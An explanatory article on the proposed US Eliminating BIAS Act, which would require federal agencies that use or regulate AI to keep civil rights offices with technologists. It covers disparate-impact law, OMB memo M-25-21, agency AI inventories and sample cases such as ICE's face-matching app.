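# The Eliminating BIAS Act and civil rights offices for AI in US federal agencies

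## What the bill would require, and the law behind it

The Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act of 2026, or Eliminating BIAS Act, is a bill in the United States Congress about discrimination by artificial intelligence (AI). Under the bill, any federal agency that uses, funds or oversees AI would need a civil rights office with technical staff. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representative Summer Lee of Pennsylvania, both Democrats, introduced it on 15 January 2026. The Senate version is S. 3680 and the House version is H.R. 7110. Markey first introduced the measure in December 2023 and Lee followed in November 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026).

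The bill has not become law. Each chamber referred its version to a committee on the day of introduction, and LegiScan (2026), a legislation tracker, showed no further action by September.

### The four parts of section 3

The bill's requirements are all in its third and last section. First, the head of each covered agency must maintain a civil rights office whose staff include "experts and technologists focused on bias, discrimination, and other harms." A covered agency is, roughly, one that uses, pays for, regulates or advises on AI that could materially affect a federal program, a regulated economic opportunity or a protected right. The bill does not define an office of civil rights, so an agency that already has one could presumably keep it and hire any of these specialists it lacks.

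Each office must report to every congressional committee with jurisdiction over its agency within a year of enactment and every two years after that. The report must cover the state of the technology in the agency's field, including its risks, and the steps the agency has taken to reduce harm. It must also describe the agency's contacts with outsiders (including industry, civil rights advocates, workers' organizations, academics and affected people) and include any recommendations for new laws or administrative action. The bill sets no separate date for opening each office, but the office would have to open well before its first report is due.

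Within the same year, the Assistant Attorney General who runs the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division must set up an interagency working group on algorithms and civil rights. Every covered agency's office belongs to it. The bill does not assign the group any tasks or require it to produce anything.

The bill also authorizes appropriations of "such sums as may be necessary" for each covered agency. An authorization only permits later funding, so the money would have to come from a separate spending law.

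The bill does not ban discriminatory algorithms or require anyone to test an algorithm before using it. A civil rights office could not order its agency to switch off a system, and an agency that ignored its office would face no penalty under the bill. People harmed by an algorithm would gain no new right to sue. The sponsors hope that staff in each agency will find discrimination and report it to Congress, and that the resulting pressure will lead the agency to fix it.

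The bill and the Trump administration use the word "bias" in different senses. In the bill, bias relates to a protected characteristic. The bill's list of these characteristics includes race, color, ethnicity, disability, age, income level, limited English proficiency and immigration status, but does not name political opinion. The administration mostly uses the word to mean political slant. In December 2025, it directed agencies to ensure that their AI tools do not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas," Nextgov/FCW reported.

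### How an algorithm can discriminate without knowing anyone's race

Most of the systems at issue find patterns in old records and apply them to new cases. Such a system can produce results that differ by race even if it isn't given data on race and nobody intends those results.

Suppose a benefits agency wants software to choose which claims its investigators should check for fraud. Fraud occurs in 5 percent of claims in each of the agency's two districts, but investigators have checked 40 percent of claims in the north and only 10 percent in the south. If they caught every fraud in the claims they checked, the agency's files show fraud in 2 percent of northern claims (40 percent of 5 percent) and 0.5 percent of southern ones. Software that learns from those files and treats unchecked claims as honest will rate a northern claim four times as risky as a southern one. If most northern claimants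 are Black and most southern claimants are white, investigators will spend most of their time on Black claimants, who commit no more fraud than anyone else.

The data were skewed because the files recorded where investigators had looked as much as where fraud had occurred. The district also served as a proxy, or stand-in, for race. Deleting it from the files might not help much, because a claimant's employer or the language of the application form can carry similar information. The agency also chose a bad target, training the software to predict *recorded* fraud when it wanted to predict fraud. If the software sends even more of the next year's checks north, that year's files will be even more skewed.

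Federal enforcement agencies described the same routes in 2024, under the previous administration. The *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), from the Justice Department and several other agencies, listed unrepresentative data, data that incorporate historical bias, correlations with protected groups, and designers' flawed assumptions about the people and procedures involved. It added that many systems are so opaque that even their developers may be unable to tell whether they are fair. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) similarly warns that hiring software can reject qualified people for reasons the employer cannot adequately explain. She is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against job discrimination.

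### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025), a briefing for Congress, describes two kinds of discrimination in American law. Disparate treatment is intentional harm based on race, sex, disability or another forbidden ground. Disparate impact is disproportionate and unjustified harm to a group from a policy that looks neutral, whatever anyone intended. If the invented agency's officials had picked the district as a way of reaching Black claimants, that would be disparate treatment. If they only wanted to catch fraud, a claimant could at most claim disparate impact.

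"Unjustified" carries a lot of weight in that definition. Courts do not condemn a rule merely because groups fare differently under it. They work through a test in three steps, which the Congressional Research Service illustrates with a stockroom employer who hires only people at least six feet tall:

1. The applicants must identify the rule and show that it causes a substantial disparity. Here the height rule excludes far more women than men.
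2. The employer must then justify the rule, for instance by showing that workers need the height to reach the shelves.
3. The applicants can still win if they prove that a less discriminatory policy would meet the same need. Step stools might do.

Such cases are hard to prove. In the first step, plaintiffs must not only show a statistical imbalance but also tie it to a particular practice.

The doctrine comes from a dispute about tests, which makes it a fairly natural fit for software that scores people. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), Black workers at a North Carolina power plant challenged a rule that anyone above the lowest tier of jobs must have a high school diploma and pass two written aptitude tests. *The Origins of Disparate Impact and How it Works*, by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition that defends the doctrine, adds that the company introduced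 the tests on the day the federal ban on job discrimination took effect. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the requirements were illegal, whatever the company had intended, because they shut out Black applicants at a much higher rate than white applicants and had no demonstrated connection with doing the jobs.

The Supreme Court decided *Griggs* under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. Congress added the disparate-impact test to Title VII in 1991. Courts and agencies have also applied the test to housing, lending and age discrimination in employment, but not every civil rights statute allows claims based on it, and neither does the Constitution.

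### Who answers to which law

Whether a person can challenge an algorithm therefore depends heavily on who is using it. People tend to think first of Title VI of the same 1964 act, which forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal financial assistance. It binds recipients of federal money, such as state agencies, universities and police departments. The Justice Department's *Title VI Legal Manual* states that "Title VI does not apply to the federal government."

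According to the manual, Title VI does not cover programs that the federal government runs itself, such as air traffic control, or payments that go straight to individuals, such as Social Security and veterans' pensions. Selling goods or services to the government at market value does not make a company a recipient. Title VI would therefore bind a state agency that had a federal grant and used the fraud software described above, but not a federal agency that bought the same software for its own benefit program. The sale alone would not bring the vendor under Title VI either.

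Even for recipients, the Supreme Court reads Title VI as banning only intentional discrimination. For decades agencies' regulations also barred methods with discriminatory effects, although the Court ruled in 2001 that private plaintiffs could not sue to enforce those regulations. The Justice Department's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025) deleted the effects provisions from the department's rules on 10 December 2025, as part of the administration's campaign against disparate-impact liability.

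The Constitution is the first limit on how a federal agency runs its own programs. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to discriminate invidiously, but the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a plaintiff who invokes it must show a discriminatory purpose. Applicants to the District of Columbia police had to score at least 40 out of 80 on "Test 21," a vocabulary and reading test that the federal Civil Service Commission had developed and that agencies used throughout the federal service. Black applicants failed it at about four times the rate of white applicants, but nobody alleged that officials meant to exclude them. A court of appeals applied the reasoning of *Griggs* and ruled for the applicants. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that an official act does not violate the Constitution "solely because it has a racially disproportionate impact."

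Some statutes cover discrimination that the Constitution does not. Congress extended Title VII to federal employees in 1972, but this did not help the plaintiffs in *Davis*, who had sued in 1970 and never added a Title VII claim. Today, an agency that screens job applicants with an algorithm must comply with Title VII. Protection against disability discrimination is broader because Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which the Labor Department reproduces as *Section 794. Nondiscrimination under Federal grants and programs*, covers programs "conducted by any Executive agency" as well as those that agencies fund. It would apply to a federal benefits algorithm that excluded people solely because of a disability.

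It is less clear whether section 504 covers unintended effects. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights lists it among the statutes that do, but the Congressional Research Service calls the question unsettled. The Research Service's reading is safer because the Leadership Conference is arguing for the doctrine.

Suppose a federal agency's fraud software disproportionately harms Black claimants, though nobody intended it to. Title VI does not apply to the agency, the Fifth Amendment requires proof of discriminatory purpose, section 504 concerns disability, and Title VII concerns employment. None of these laws makes the disparity unlawful by itself. The Eliminating BIAS Act would not change that, because it contains no new prohibition. Under the Act, the agency would have staff whose job includes looking for such disparities, and they would have to report the risks to Congress whether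 or not any law forbids the result.

### What civil rights offices do, and the sponsors' case for more of them

An agency's civil rights office ordinarily handles discrimination complaints and checks compliance with anti-discrimination law. Much of this work concerns organizations outside the agency. Title VI directs each agency that distributes federal money to enforce the law's ban on discrimination against its own recipients. According to the Justice Department's manual, an office that receives a complaint must first establish that the agency funds the organization in question. It may ask the agency's grant managers, search public spending databases, or ask the organization itself. If the agency provides no funding, the office generally has no authority to investigate and must refer the complaint elsewhere or advise the person who made it.

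Agencies also issue guidance to recipients and look into their general practices. For example, the Department of Education urged schools in 2014 to avoid disparate impacts in discipline. In 2023, after a complaint, it began investigating whether universities' preference for the children of alumni had a disparate impact.

Relying on complaints is a poor way to find disparities caused by algorithms. A claimant whom the fraud software flags gets a letter from an investigator, but she does not see her score and cannot compare it with thousands of others to discover a disparity. An office that waits for complaints may therefore never receive one that identifies the problem. To find the pattern, someone has to obtain the agency's records in bulk and know how to analyze them, and lawyers and complaint investigators do not usually have that training.

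Arguing for the bill's sponsors, Senator Edward J. Markey's office said in *Sen. Markey, Rep. Lee Reintroduce Legislation to Mandate Civil Rights Offices* (2026) that many federal agencies have no civil rights office whose main mission is to protect vulnerable communities. It added that many existing offices are not required to hire people who can advise on algorithmic discrimination. Meanwhile, federal use of generative AI, which produces text and images, rose rapidly between 2023 and 2024, according to government watchdog findings cited in FedScoop's *Lawmakers call for civil rights offices at agencies to combat discrimination*.

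Markey's office did not say how many agencies lack a civil rights office or name any. Its point about expertise concerns what the law requires of agencies, but an agency may have hired technologists voluntarily. Its examples of harm come mostly from business: companies that used algorithms to hide job advertisements from users of certain gender identities, block advertisements for clothing made for people with disabilities, and charge minorities higher interest rates. Those examples support the part of the bill that covers agencies as regulators of private companies, but they are weaker evidence about the algorithms that agencies run themselves.

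## Deciding which agencies and algorithms are covered

The Eliminating BIAS Act imposes duties on each "covered agency." A body is covered if it qualifies as an agency and uses, funds, procures, helps develop, oversees, regulates or advises on a "covered algorithm." An algorithm is covered if it is complex enough and could materially affect a program, an economic opportunity or a right. A single covered algorithm makes the whole agency subject to the duties. The bill does not assign anyone to settle doubtful cases, so agency heads would presumably decide for themselves. Because the bill contains no penalties, an agency that read the definitions narrowly would risk little more than complaints from Congress.

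### The bill's test, step by step

The bill uses the definition of "agency" in section 3502 of title 44 of the US Code. That definition covers executive departments, military departments, government corporations, independent regulatory agencies and any "other establishment in the executive branch," including the Executive Office of the President. It doesn't cover Congress or the courts, which belong to other branches. The statute also excludes the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor), the Federal Election Commission, the governments of the District of Columbia and the territories, and facilities that the government owns but contractors operate, including laboratories that do national defense research.

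The exclusion of laboratories would have a limited effect. Contractors run the Los Alamos and Oak Ridge national laboratories for the Department of Energy, so neither laboratory would need its own civil rights office. But the department is an agency and pays for the laboratories' work, so a covered algorithm at Oak Ridge would make the department a covered agency. Similarly, a state welfare office is not an agency under section 3502, but a federal department would be a covered agency if it funded the state's eligibility software.

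The boundaries of a single agency are less clear. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is a bureau of the Department of Homeland Security. The department is plainly an agency, but ICE might also be one itself, as an "other establishment." If only the department counts, one civil rights office could serve all of it. If bureaus count too, ICE and each of the department's other bureaus would need an office with its own technologists. The statute lists military departments separately from executive departments, so the Army, Navy and Air Force would each seem to need an office in addition to the Defense Department's.

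The second step is to determine how the agency is involved with the algorithm. An agency meets this test if it uses, funds, buys or helps develop the algorithm, or if it oversees, regulates or advises on the algorithm's development or use. An agency with no AI of its own can therefore still be a covered agency.

The third step is to check the process's complexity. The bill covers computational processes that use machine learning, natural language processing or other AI techniques, and any techniques "of similar or greater complexity." It also covers a process "derived from" one of these. For example, analysts might use machine learning to find the five facts that best predict whether a borrower will miss payments on a federal loan, then turn them into a simple points formula in a spreadsheet. The formula itself doesn't use machine learning, but it is derived from a process that did, so it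 meets this test. If officials had chosen the same points themselves, the formula would probably not meet it.

Many government systems fall between simple software and machine learning, such as a benefits program that applies thousands of hand-written rules. The bill does not specify how to measure complexity, so it is unclear whether such a program is as complex as machine learning. This gap matters because a hand-written rule can exclude a group just as effectively as a learned one, as the diploma requirement in *Griggs* did without a computer.

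The last and loosest step requires the algorithm to have "the potential to have a material effect" on a program that an agency operates or funds, an economic opportunity that an agency regulates, or rights that an agency protects. The effect may be on access, eligibility, cost or terms, but it may also be on the program's "impact." Read literally, the bill therefore covers software that sorts satellite images for NASA, because the software could materially affect the impact of a NASA research program even if nobody outside the agency gains or loses by it. The literal reading would do little harm, though, because the office's reports concern harms connected with protected characteristics, and the office would have few of those to report about satellite images.

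### The rules already in force

Agencies already sort their AI under memo M-25-21, issued on 3 April 2025 by the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), takes its definition of "agency" from the same statute as the bill but covers a smaller range of activity. It governs AI that agencies develop, use or acquire, or that others develop, use or acquire on their behalf. It does not govern how agencies regulate private companies' AI, the technical standards they write for the general public, or AI that is part of a national security system.

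The memo's strictest requirements apply only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, access to housing or credit, critical government services, or health and safety. Vought listed 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the AI is a principal basis for an agency's decision. They include medical diagnosis, face matching in law enforcement, immigration risk assessments, detection of fraud in government services, and the screening of applicants for federal jobs. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition can remove it from the category by explaining why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

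An agency with a high-impact use must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deploying it.
2. Complete an impact assessment.
3. Monitor the system for adverse effects.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate."
7. Let users and the public send in feedback.

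The second practice, the assessment, is the most demanding requirement. It must describe the system's purpose, the quality of its data and its potential effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. Agencies had a year to put all this in place, and they must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that does not comply.

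On paper, M-25-21 goes further than the Eliminating BIAS Act, which neither requires tests nor bars the use of any system. But a budget director can withdraw a memo at any time, as Vought withdrew his predecessor's, and M-25-21 creates no rights for the public. A Chief AI Officer may also waive a required practice for a particular system after finding in writing that it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." Pilot projects are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them.

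The officials who apply these rules also have reasons to favor using the AI. The Chief AI Officer must both promote AI adoption across the agency and oversee its risks, and the memo encourages agencies to let the officials responsible for a program's results accept the risk of its AI. Large agencies must include civil rights staff on their AI governance boards, but the memo does not give those staff a veto. The sponsors can fairly argue that a separate civil rights office would be more willing to question a convenient label.

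### What the 2025 memo kept and dropped on discrimination

Vought's memo replaced M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (Young, 2024). In that memo, Young, the Biden administration's budget director, set up much of the present system, including the Chief AI Officers and the duty to apply minimum practices to the riskiest uses. Vought kept that framework but changed how it treats discrimination.

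Young had required agencies to report "risks of inequitable outcomes" in their AI use case inventories, the yearly public lists of how they use AI. Chief AI Officers had to promote equity in their agencies' AI governance and look for uses that would advance "equitable outcomes." M-25-21 has none of these requirements and refers instead to "unlawful discrimination," which agencies must plan to mitigate if they anticipate it in their impact assessments. Agencies must also monitor high-impact systems for effects that may violate civil rights laws, and describe any information in the data about legally protected classes.

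An outcome can be inequitable without being unlawful, as with the fraud software that sent investigators disproportionately to Black claimants. Young's memo would have required the agency to report this risk in its inventory, while under Vought's the agency could take no action if it concluded that the disparity was lawful. The bill resembles Young's memo because it requires reports on "bias, discrimination, and other harms" whether or not they break a law.

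The inventory form also changed, and the version in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* has a field for the demographic variables that a model explicitly uses, but none for whether the model's results differ between groups. An agency whose fraud software used district instead of race could truthfully answer that the software used no racial data.

### The dispute over "principal basis"

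Critics of M-25-21 have concentrated on the phrase "principal basis." The 2024 rules flagged AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes, according to Valerie Wirtschafter's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026). M-25-21 flags AI only if it is a principal basis for them. If an officer weighs a risk score alongside a case file and an interview, the score may significantly influence her decision without being a principal basis for it.

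Wirtschafter called the definition "extremely narrow" in an interview for FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, had a different objection. She told FedScoop that high-impact systems usually give information to a person, who then decides, and that it "can be really hard to tell" how much the decision depends on the software. She thought the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She said it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

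Vought's memo has a reason to draw a line somewhere. It calls for safeguards in proportion to risk, and an agency that had to write an impact assessment for every search tool would have less time for the systems that can do serious damage. Under the memo, a use can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the safeguards just by having someone approve the result. I think Friedler's objection still holds, because the line depends on how far officials rely on the software, and an inventory entry can't show that.

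Agencies have applied the high-impact category differently. Brookings found that ICE excluded any use whose output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), in the same department, kept such uses in the category while noting that the output was not the "sole basis" for action. Two Justice Department offices gave different labels to what appears to be the same prison risk tool.

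Agencies still label many uses high-impact despite the new wording. Wirtschafter could match 207 uses that agencies had flagged in 2024 with entries in the 2025 inventories. Agencies kept the high-impact label for 175 of them and downgraded 32, while upgrading eight other uses. For more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Some of the downgraded systems are ones a civil rights office would want to examine. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including software that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first.

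### What the inventories count

Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. They classed 445 of these, or about 12 percent, as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of the 445. Agencies separately listed another 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not.

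The total is higher than the number of systems in operation. Where agencies gave a stage of development, nearly 60 percent of uses were still pilots or had not yet been deployed, and the inventories also list some retired systems. The high-impact figures depend partly on how each agency labeled its uses. The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most uses of any agency, 447, but labeled very few of them high-impact, which FedScoop found surprising for a department responsible for public health.

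News outlets report different growth rates for the total number of AI uses because they start from different 2024 counts. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, a page run by the government's chief information officers, gave a first count of just over 1,700 uses in December 2024. Government Executive started from 1,757 and reported a 105 percent rise. But the 2024 inventory eventually reached 2,133 uses, according to FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*, which makes the rise 69 percent. The lower figure is better because it compares two complete inventories.

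Even the 69 percent rise overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to list research and development projects it had previously left out. Without NASA, the rise is about 51 percent, and some of that probably also reflects better reporting.

### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact uses or end those uses. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

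Veterans Affairs, which had the most to do, filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and avoided the requirements for four more by retiring them or moving them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department reported full compliance for its single high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from records. NASA also claimed to comply, but its inventory showed no completed independent review for its one high-impact use. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation did not answer FedScoop or post updated inventories.

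The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified an AI records management system as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did the same with two Microsoft products at Oak Ridge, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, which exempted them from the safeguards. The new labels may well be right, although the timing looks bad. General office software is rarely a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights, and the original labels may have been overcautious. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an agency is correcting a mistake or avoiding the safeguards unless it explains the change.

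Waivers were rare. Agencies have little need for them if they can label a use as not high-impact or call it a pilot. The Department of Energy used a waiver at Los Alamos to skip the independent review of a document search tool, even though it had also labelled the tool as not high-impact.

Wirtschafter reported in mid-April that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards, a worse result than the agencies' statements suggest. She counted a safeguard as missing if the agency described it as in progress, which is fair for a system already in use. Agencies may have done the work without reporting it, but nobody outside them can check without the missing information.

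Agencies also complied late under the previous administration. The 2024 memo required them to adopt safeguards by 1 December of that year, but 206 AI uses affecting rights or safety received extensions of up to a year, according to the CIO Council. The council's first count found only 227 such uses in total.

Homeland Security finally updated its inventory in July 2026. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the department filled in most of the missing safeguard information but also removed some. CBP downgraded an identity tool for travelers without giving a reason and erased its published safeguard information. ICE moved a license plate reader back to the pilot stage, though the department had listed it as operational since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard fields. The department did explain its downgrade of a visa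 database that uses face recognition to detect fraud, saying that the database's output was not a principal basis for any decision. The Transportation Security Administration, by contrast, raised its "Answer Engine" to high-impact.

ICE also retired two high-impact tools. One had screened job applicants' resumes since January. The other, Hurricane Score, had rated noncitizens since 2019 on a scale of one to five for how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. The department did not comment to FedScoop, so it is unclear whether the safeguards contributed to either decision.

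A civil rights office set up under the bill could use these inventories as its first list of algorithms. It should start with the 110 uses that agencies ruled out and the ones they relabelled, because the bill's test doesn't depend on the memo's labels. It would then have to look for algorithms the inventories omit, including those the agency only regulates or funds.

### Six cases under both tests

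The table applies the memo and the bill to five real entries and one invented regulator.

| Case | Memo M-25-21 | Eliminating BIAS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile Fortify, a face-matching app (ICE and CBP) | High-impact | Covered |
| Colonoscopy aid (Veterans Affairs) | High-impact | Covered |
| ELITE, a tool for finding addresses (ICE) | Presumed high-impact, then ruled out | Covered |
| Office chatbot (Oak Ridge) | Not high-impact, after relabelling | Depends on what staff use it for |
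| Grant-screening tool (Health and Human Services) | Depends on how far staff rely on it | Covered |
| Lending regulator with no AI of its own | Regulatory work is outside the memo | Covered |

Mobile Fortify is the easiest case. Immigration agents use the app to photograph a person's face, fingerprints or identity documents. ICE sends the images to CBP, whose systems compare them with government records and return possible matches. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) puts the database at 1.2 billion images. ICE and CBP both call the app high-impact. It passes every step of the bill's coverage test because it uses AI and can materially affect how an enforcement program treats people. ICE is covered even though it does not own the matching models, because using an algorithm is enough.

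The app also shows that a correct label can achieve little. ICE deployed it on 20 May 2025. Eight months later, DHS's inventory entry, *Mobile Fortify*, still listed the testing that should come before deployment as "in-progress," along with the impact assessment, independent review and appeal process. ICE was not in breach of the memo, because the deadline had not yet passed. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, objected in a coalition letter that ICE had not done a privacy impact assessment specifically for the app. Privacy officers had decided that existing documents were sufficient.

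Some local police already have access to an ICE face recognition app, and a Homeland Security document sets out plans to issue local police the technology that immigration agents use (Anderson, 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*). More than a thousand agencies could receive such an app (Cox, 2026, *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*). A police department is not an agency under section 3502, so it would not need a civil rights office. Homeland Security would still have to report on the technology it supplied, and a sensible report would include how the police used it.

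The colonoscopy aid helps Veterans Affairs staff review colonoscopy results. Diagnosis is on the memo's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, and the department labels the tool high-impact even though a clinician is involved. The bill covers the tool because veterans' health care is a program that an agency operates. If the software missed more disease in one group of patients than in another, that disparity would belong in the office's report.

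The two tests give different results for ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that uses generative AI to extract information from records such as warrants. Homeland Security decided that ELITE was not high-impact because it produces only "normalized address data," according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. The bill requires only a potential material effect. ELITE meets that test because an address can determine whose door officers knock on, and a wrong one could send them to the wrong family. The department still has a point, since an address does not decide whether to arrest someone.

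It is harder to tell whether the bill covers an office chatbot. OMB lets agencies report everyday uses of commercial AI, such as drafting documents or summarizing long reports, as a group instead of one by one, unless a use is high-impact. A chatbot used to tidy up emails has no material effect on a federal program, but it might have one if a caseworker used it to summarize disability claims and it left out medical evidence. The bill covers algorithms with the "potential" for such an effect, but does not make clear whether that potential depends on how staff actually use the chatbot or on any way they could use it. The second reading would cover practically every agency that has bought a chatbot.

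The grant-screening tool belongs to the Administration for Children and Families, part of Health and Human Services. It looks for grants that conflict with President Trump's executive orders against diversity, equity and inclusion programs, and a companion tool does the same for job descriptions. The software is a principal basis for a decision if staff cut a grant mainly because it was flagged, but the agency can argue otherwise if staff read each flagged grant and decide for themselves. The bill covers the tool either way, regardless of its purpose, because it can affect the availability of federal grants. The civil rights office would have to examine whether the tool flagged grants that serve particular racial groups or disabled people more often than others, and then report to Congress on a tool that its own agency adopted to carry out the president's orders.

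The last case is an invented agency that supervises lenders and uses no AI. OMB would still require it to name a Chief AI Officer, post a notice that it uses no AI, and file a similar statement every two years. The OMB memo does not govern its work on lenders' credit-scoring software, because that work is regulation. Under the bill, that work alone would make it a covered agency, because credit is an economic opportunity that it regulates. It would need a civil rights office with technologists who understood the lenders' systems. Real regulators often use some AI as well; the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists the central bank's own uses. The bill adds most to the present rules where an agency regulates other organizations' use of AI, as in the sponsors' examples of biased advertising and lending.

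### Defense and intelligence bodies

The bill has no exemption for national security. Section 3502 expressly includes the military departments, and an intelligence agency such as the CIA seems to be an "other establishment in the executive branch."

The current rules are much less strict for these agencies. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices or publish inventories. The Defense Department does not have to publish an inventory either, but it must apply the minimum practices to high-impact AI outside national security systems. The memo does not apply within those systems. The bill's text offers no support for similar exemptions, although officials who have worked under them for years may assume it includes them.

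Software that ranks Army officers for promotion or screens applicants to the CIA can discriminate in the same ways as any other hiring tool, so covering it would be unremarkable. Covering surveillance software would be stranger. Nationality is a protected characteristic in the bill, and software that picks out foreign surveillance targets could materially affect the impact of an agency's program. On a literal reading, the CIA's civil rights office would have to report to Congress on how that software treats foreigners. The bill does not limit its protection to people in the United States, and it has no provision for classified information. A sentence explicitly including or exempting the intelligence agencies would settle whether the bill covers them.

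## Setting up and staffing the office

Section 3(a) of the bill requires a covered agency to have an office of civil rights that "employs experts and technologists," but specifies almost nothing else about the office. Agency heads would have to design a strong office themselves, and could comply with the bill by doing very little.

### What section 3(a) leaves open

The bill sets no deadline for opening the office, so an agency head could wait until the eleventh month after enactment and leave the new staff four weeks to write their first report.

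The bill sets no minimum size for the office. It requires "experts and technologists", in the plural, so an office made up entirely of complaint investigators would presumably break the law, but two or three specialists might be enough, even at a department with hundreds of thousands of employees. The bill doesn't define either word, so a lawyer who had written an article about algorithms could count as an expert, and the person who maintains the complaints database as a technologist.

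The bill gives technologists no right to see code or data, which is a bigger problem. To check the fraud software in the earlier example, a technologist would need the claims, the software's score for each one, and the results of the investigations. She might also need the model itself, which a vendor may treat as a trade secret. She would have to ask the program's managers for all of this, and even willing managers might be unable to help if their contract with the vendor didn't allow outside testing.

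Staff have trouble getting access even when nobody is trying to keep them out. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), a report to President Biden from the group running his AI hiring drive, included a survey of 161 federal employees at 36 agencies. About half said they lacked the datasets, software or computing power needed to build, test or audit AI, and the same number said there was no clear process for requesting them. The survey was small, but an auditor whose findings might embarrass a program is unlikely to get better access.

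The office also has no power to halt a system, and the bill doesn't specify whom the office reports to. An agency head could fill all these gaps with an internal order, but the next agency head could cancel it just as easily. Such an order might give the office access to every algorithm the agency uses and let it delay a launch until the agency head approved it in writing.

### What the 2019 evaluation found

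Federal agencies have run civil rights offices for decades. In *Are Rights a Reality?*, the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2019), an independent bipartisan body that advises the president and Congress, evaluated 13 agencies' enforcement work during fiscal years 2016 through 2018. A majority of the commissioners concluded that the agencies generally lacked the resources to investigate and resolve the complaints they received.

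The majority recommended that each office have enough staff to start its own reviews as well as answer complaints, with Congress determining the baseline number. Each office should also take part in its agency's decisions on policy and grants, and have the power to compel organizations under the agency's jurisdiction to resolve violations, a power some offices lacked. In December 2019 the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights added that Congress should hold a public hearing on each office at least once a year.

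The power to compel would help an office deal with a university or state agency that used a discriminatory algorithm, but not with an algorithm that the office's own agency ran, because the recommendation concerns outside organizations.

The offices varied greatly in size. The figures in the table come from the evaluation, as reported in the Federalist Society's *Civil Rights Commission Publishes New Report on Civil Rights Enforcement*. The last column shows each office's budget per staff member.

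| Office | Full-time staff | Annual budget, around 2018 | Budget per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | 1,968 | $379.5 million | $193,000 |
| Justice Department, Civil Rights Division | 566 | $149 million | $263,000 |
| Veterans Affairs, Office of Resolution Management | 296 | just under $47 million | $159,000 |
| Homeland Security, Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties | 95 | $23.6 million | $248,000 |
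| Transportation, Office of Civil Rights | 30 | $9.5 million | $317,000 |
| Environmental Protection Agency, external compliance office | 12 | a little over $2 million | about $170,000 |
| Treasury, external civil rights work | about 3 | $0.5 million | about $170,000 |

The Interior Department had two people in its Public Civil Rights Division. At that size, one resignation halves the office.

The Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group, published these figures with a commentary that disputes the claim of underfunding. The commentary objects that the majority never defined adequate funding and that the largest bodies had budgets in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Congress had also raised appropriations for seven civil rights agencies over the period, as the Commission acknowledged. These points are reasonable for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission but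 less convincing for Interior, where the two employees would struggle to audit a single complicated system on top of their existing work.

R. Shep Melnick, a political scientist at Boston College, made a more basic criticism in Education Next's *The Mismeasure of "Enforcement"*. He argued that the evaluation could not show how well civil rights offices reduce discrimination, because nobody has a reliable way to measure that. Most offices count how many complaints they resolve on time, and an office can improve that number by closing cases quickly without finding a violation. If Melnick is right, the Commission's recommendations are based on the judgment of experienced people, not on a comparison of offices that worked with offices that failed. The same limit applies to any advice on designing an office under the bill.

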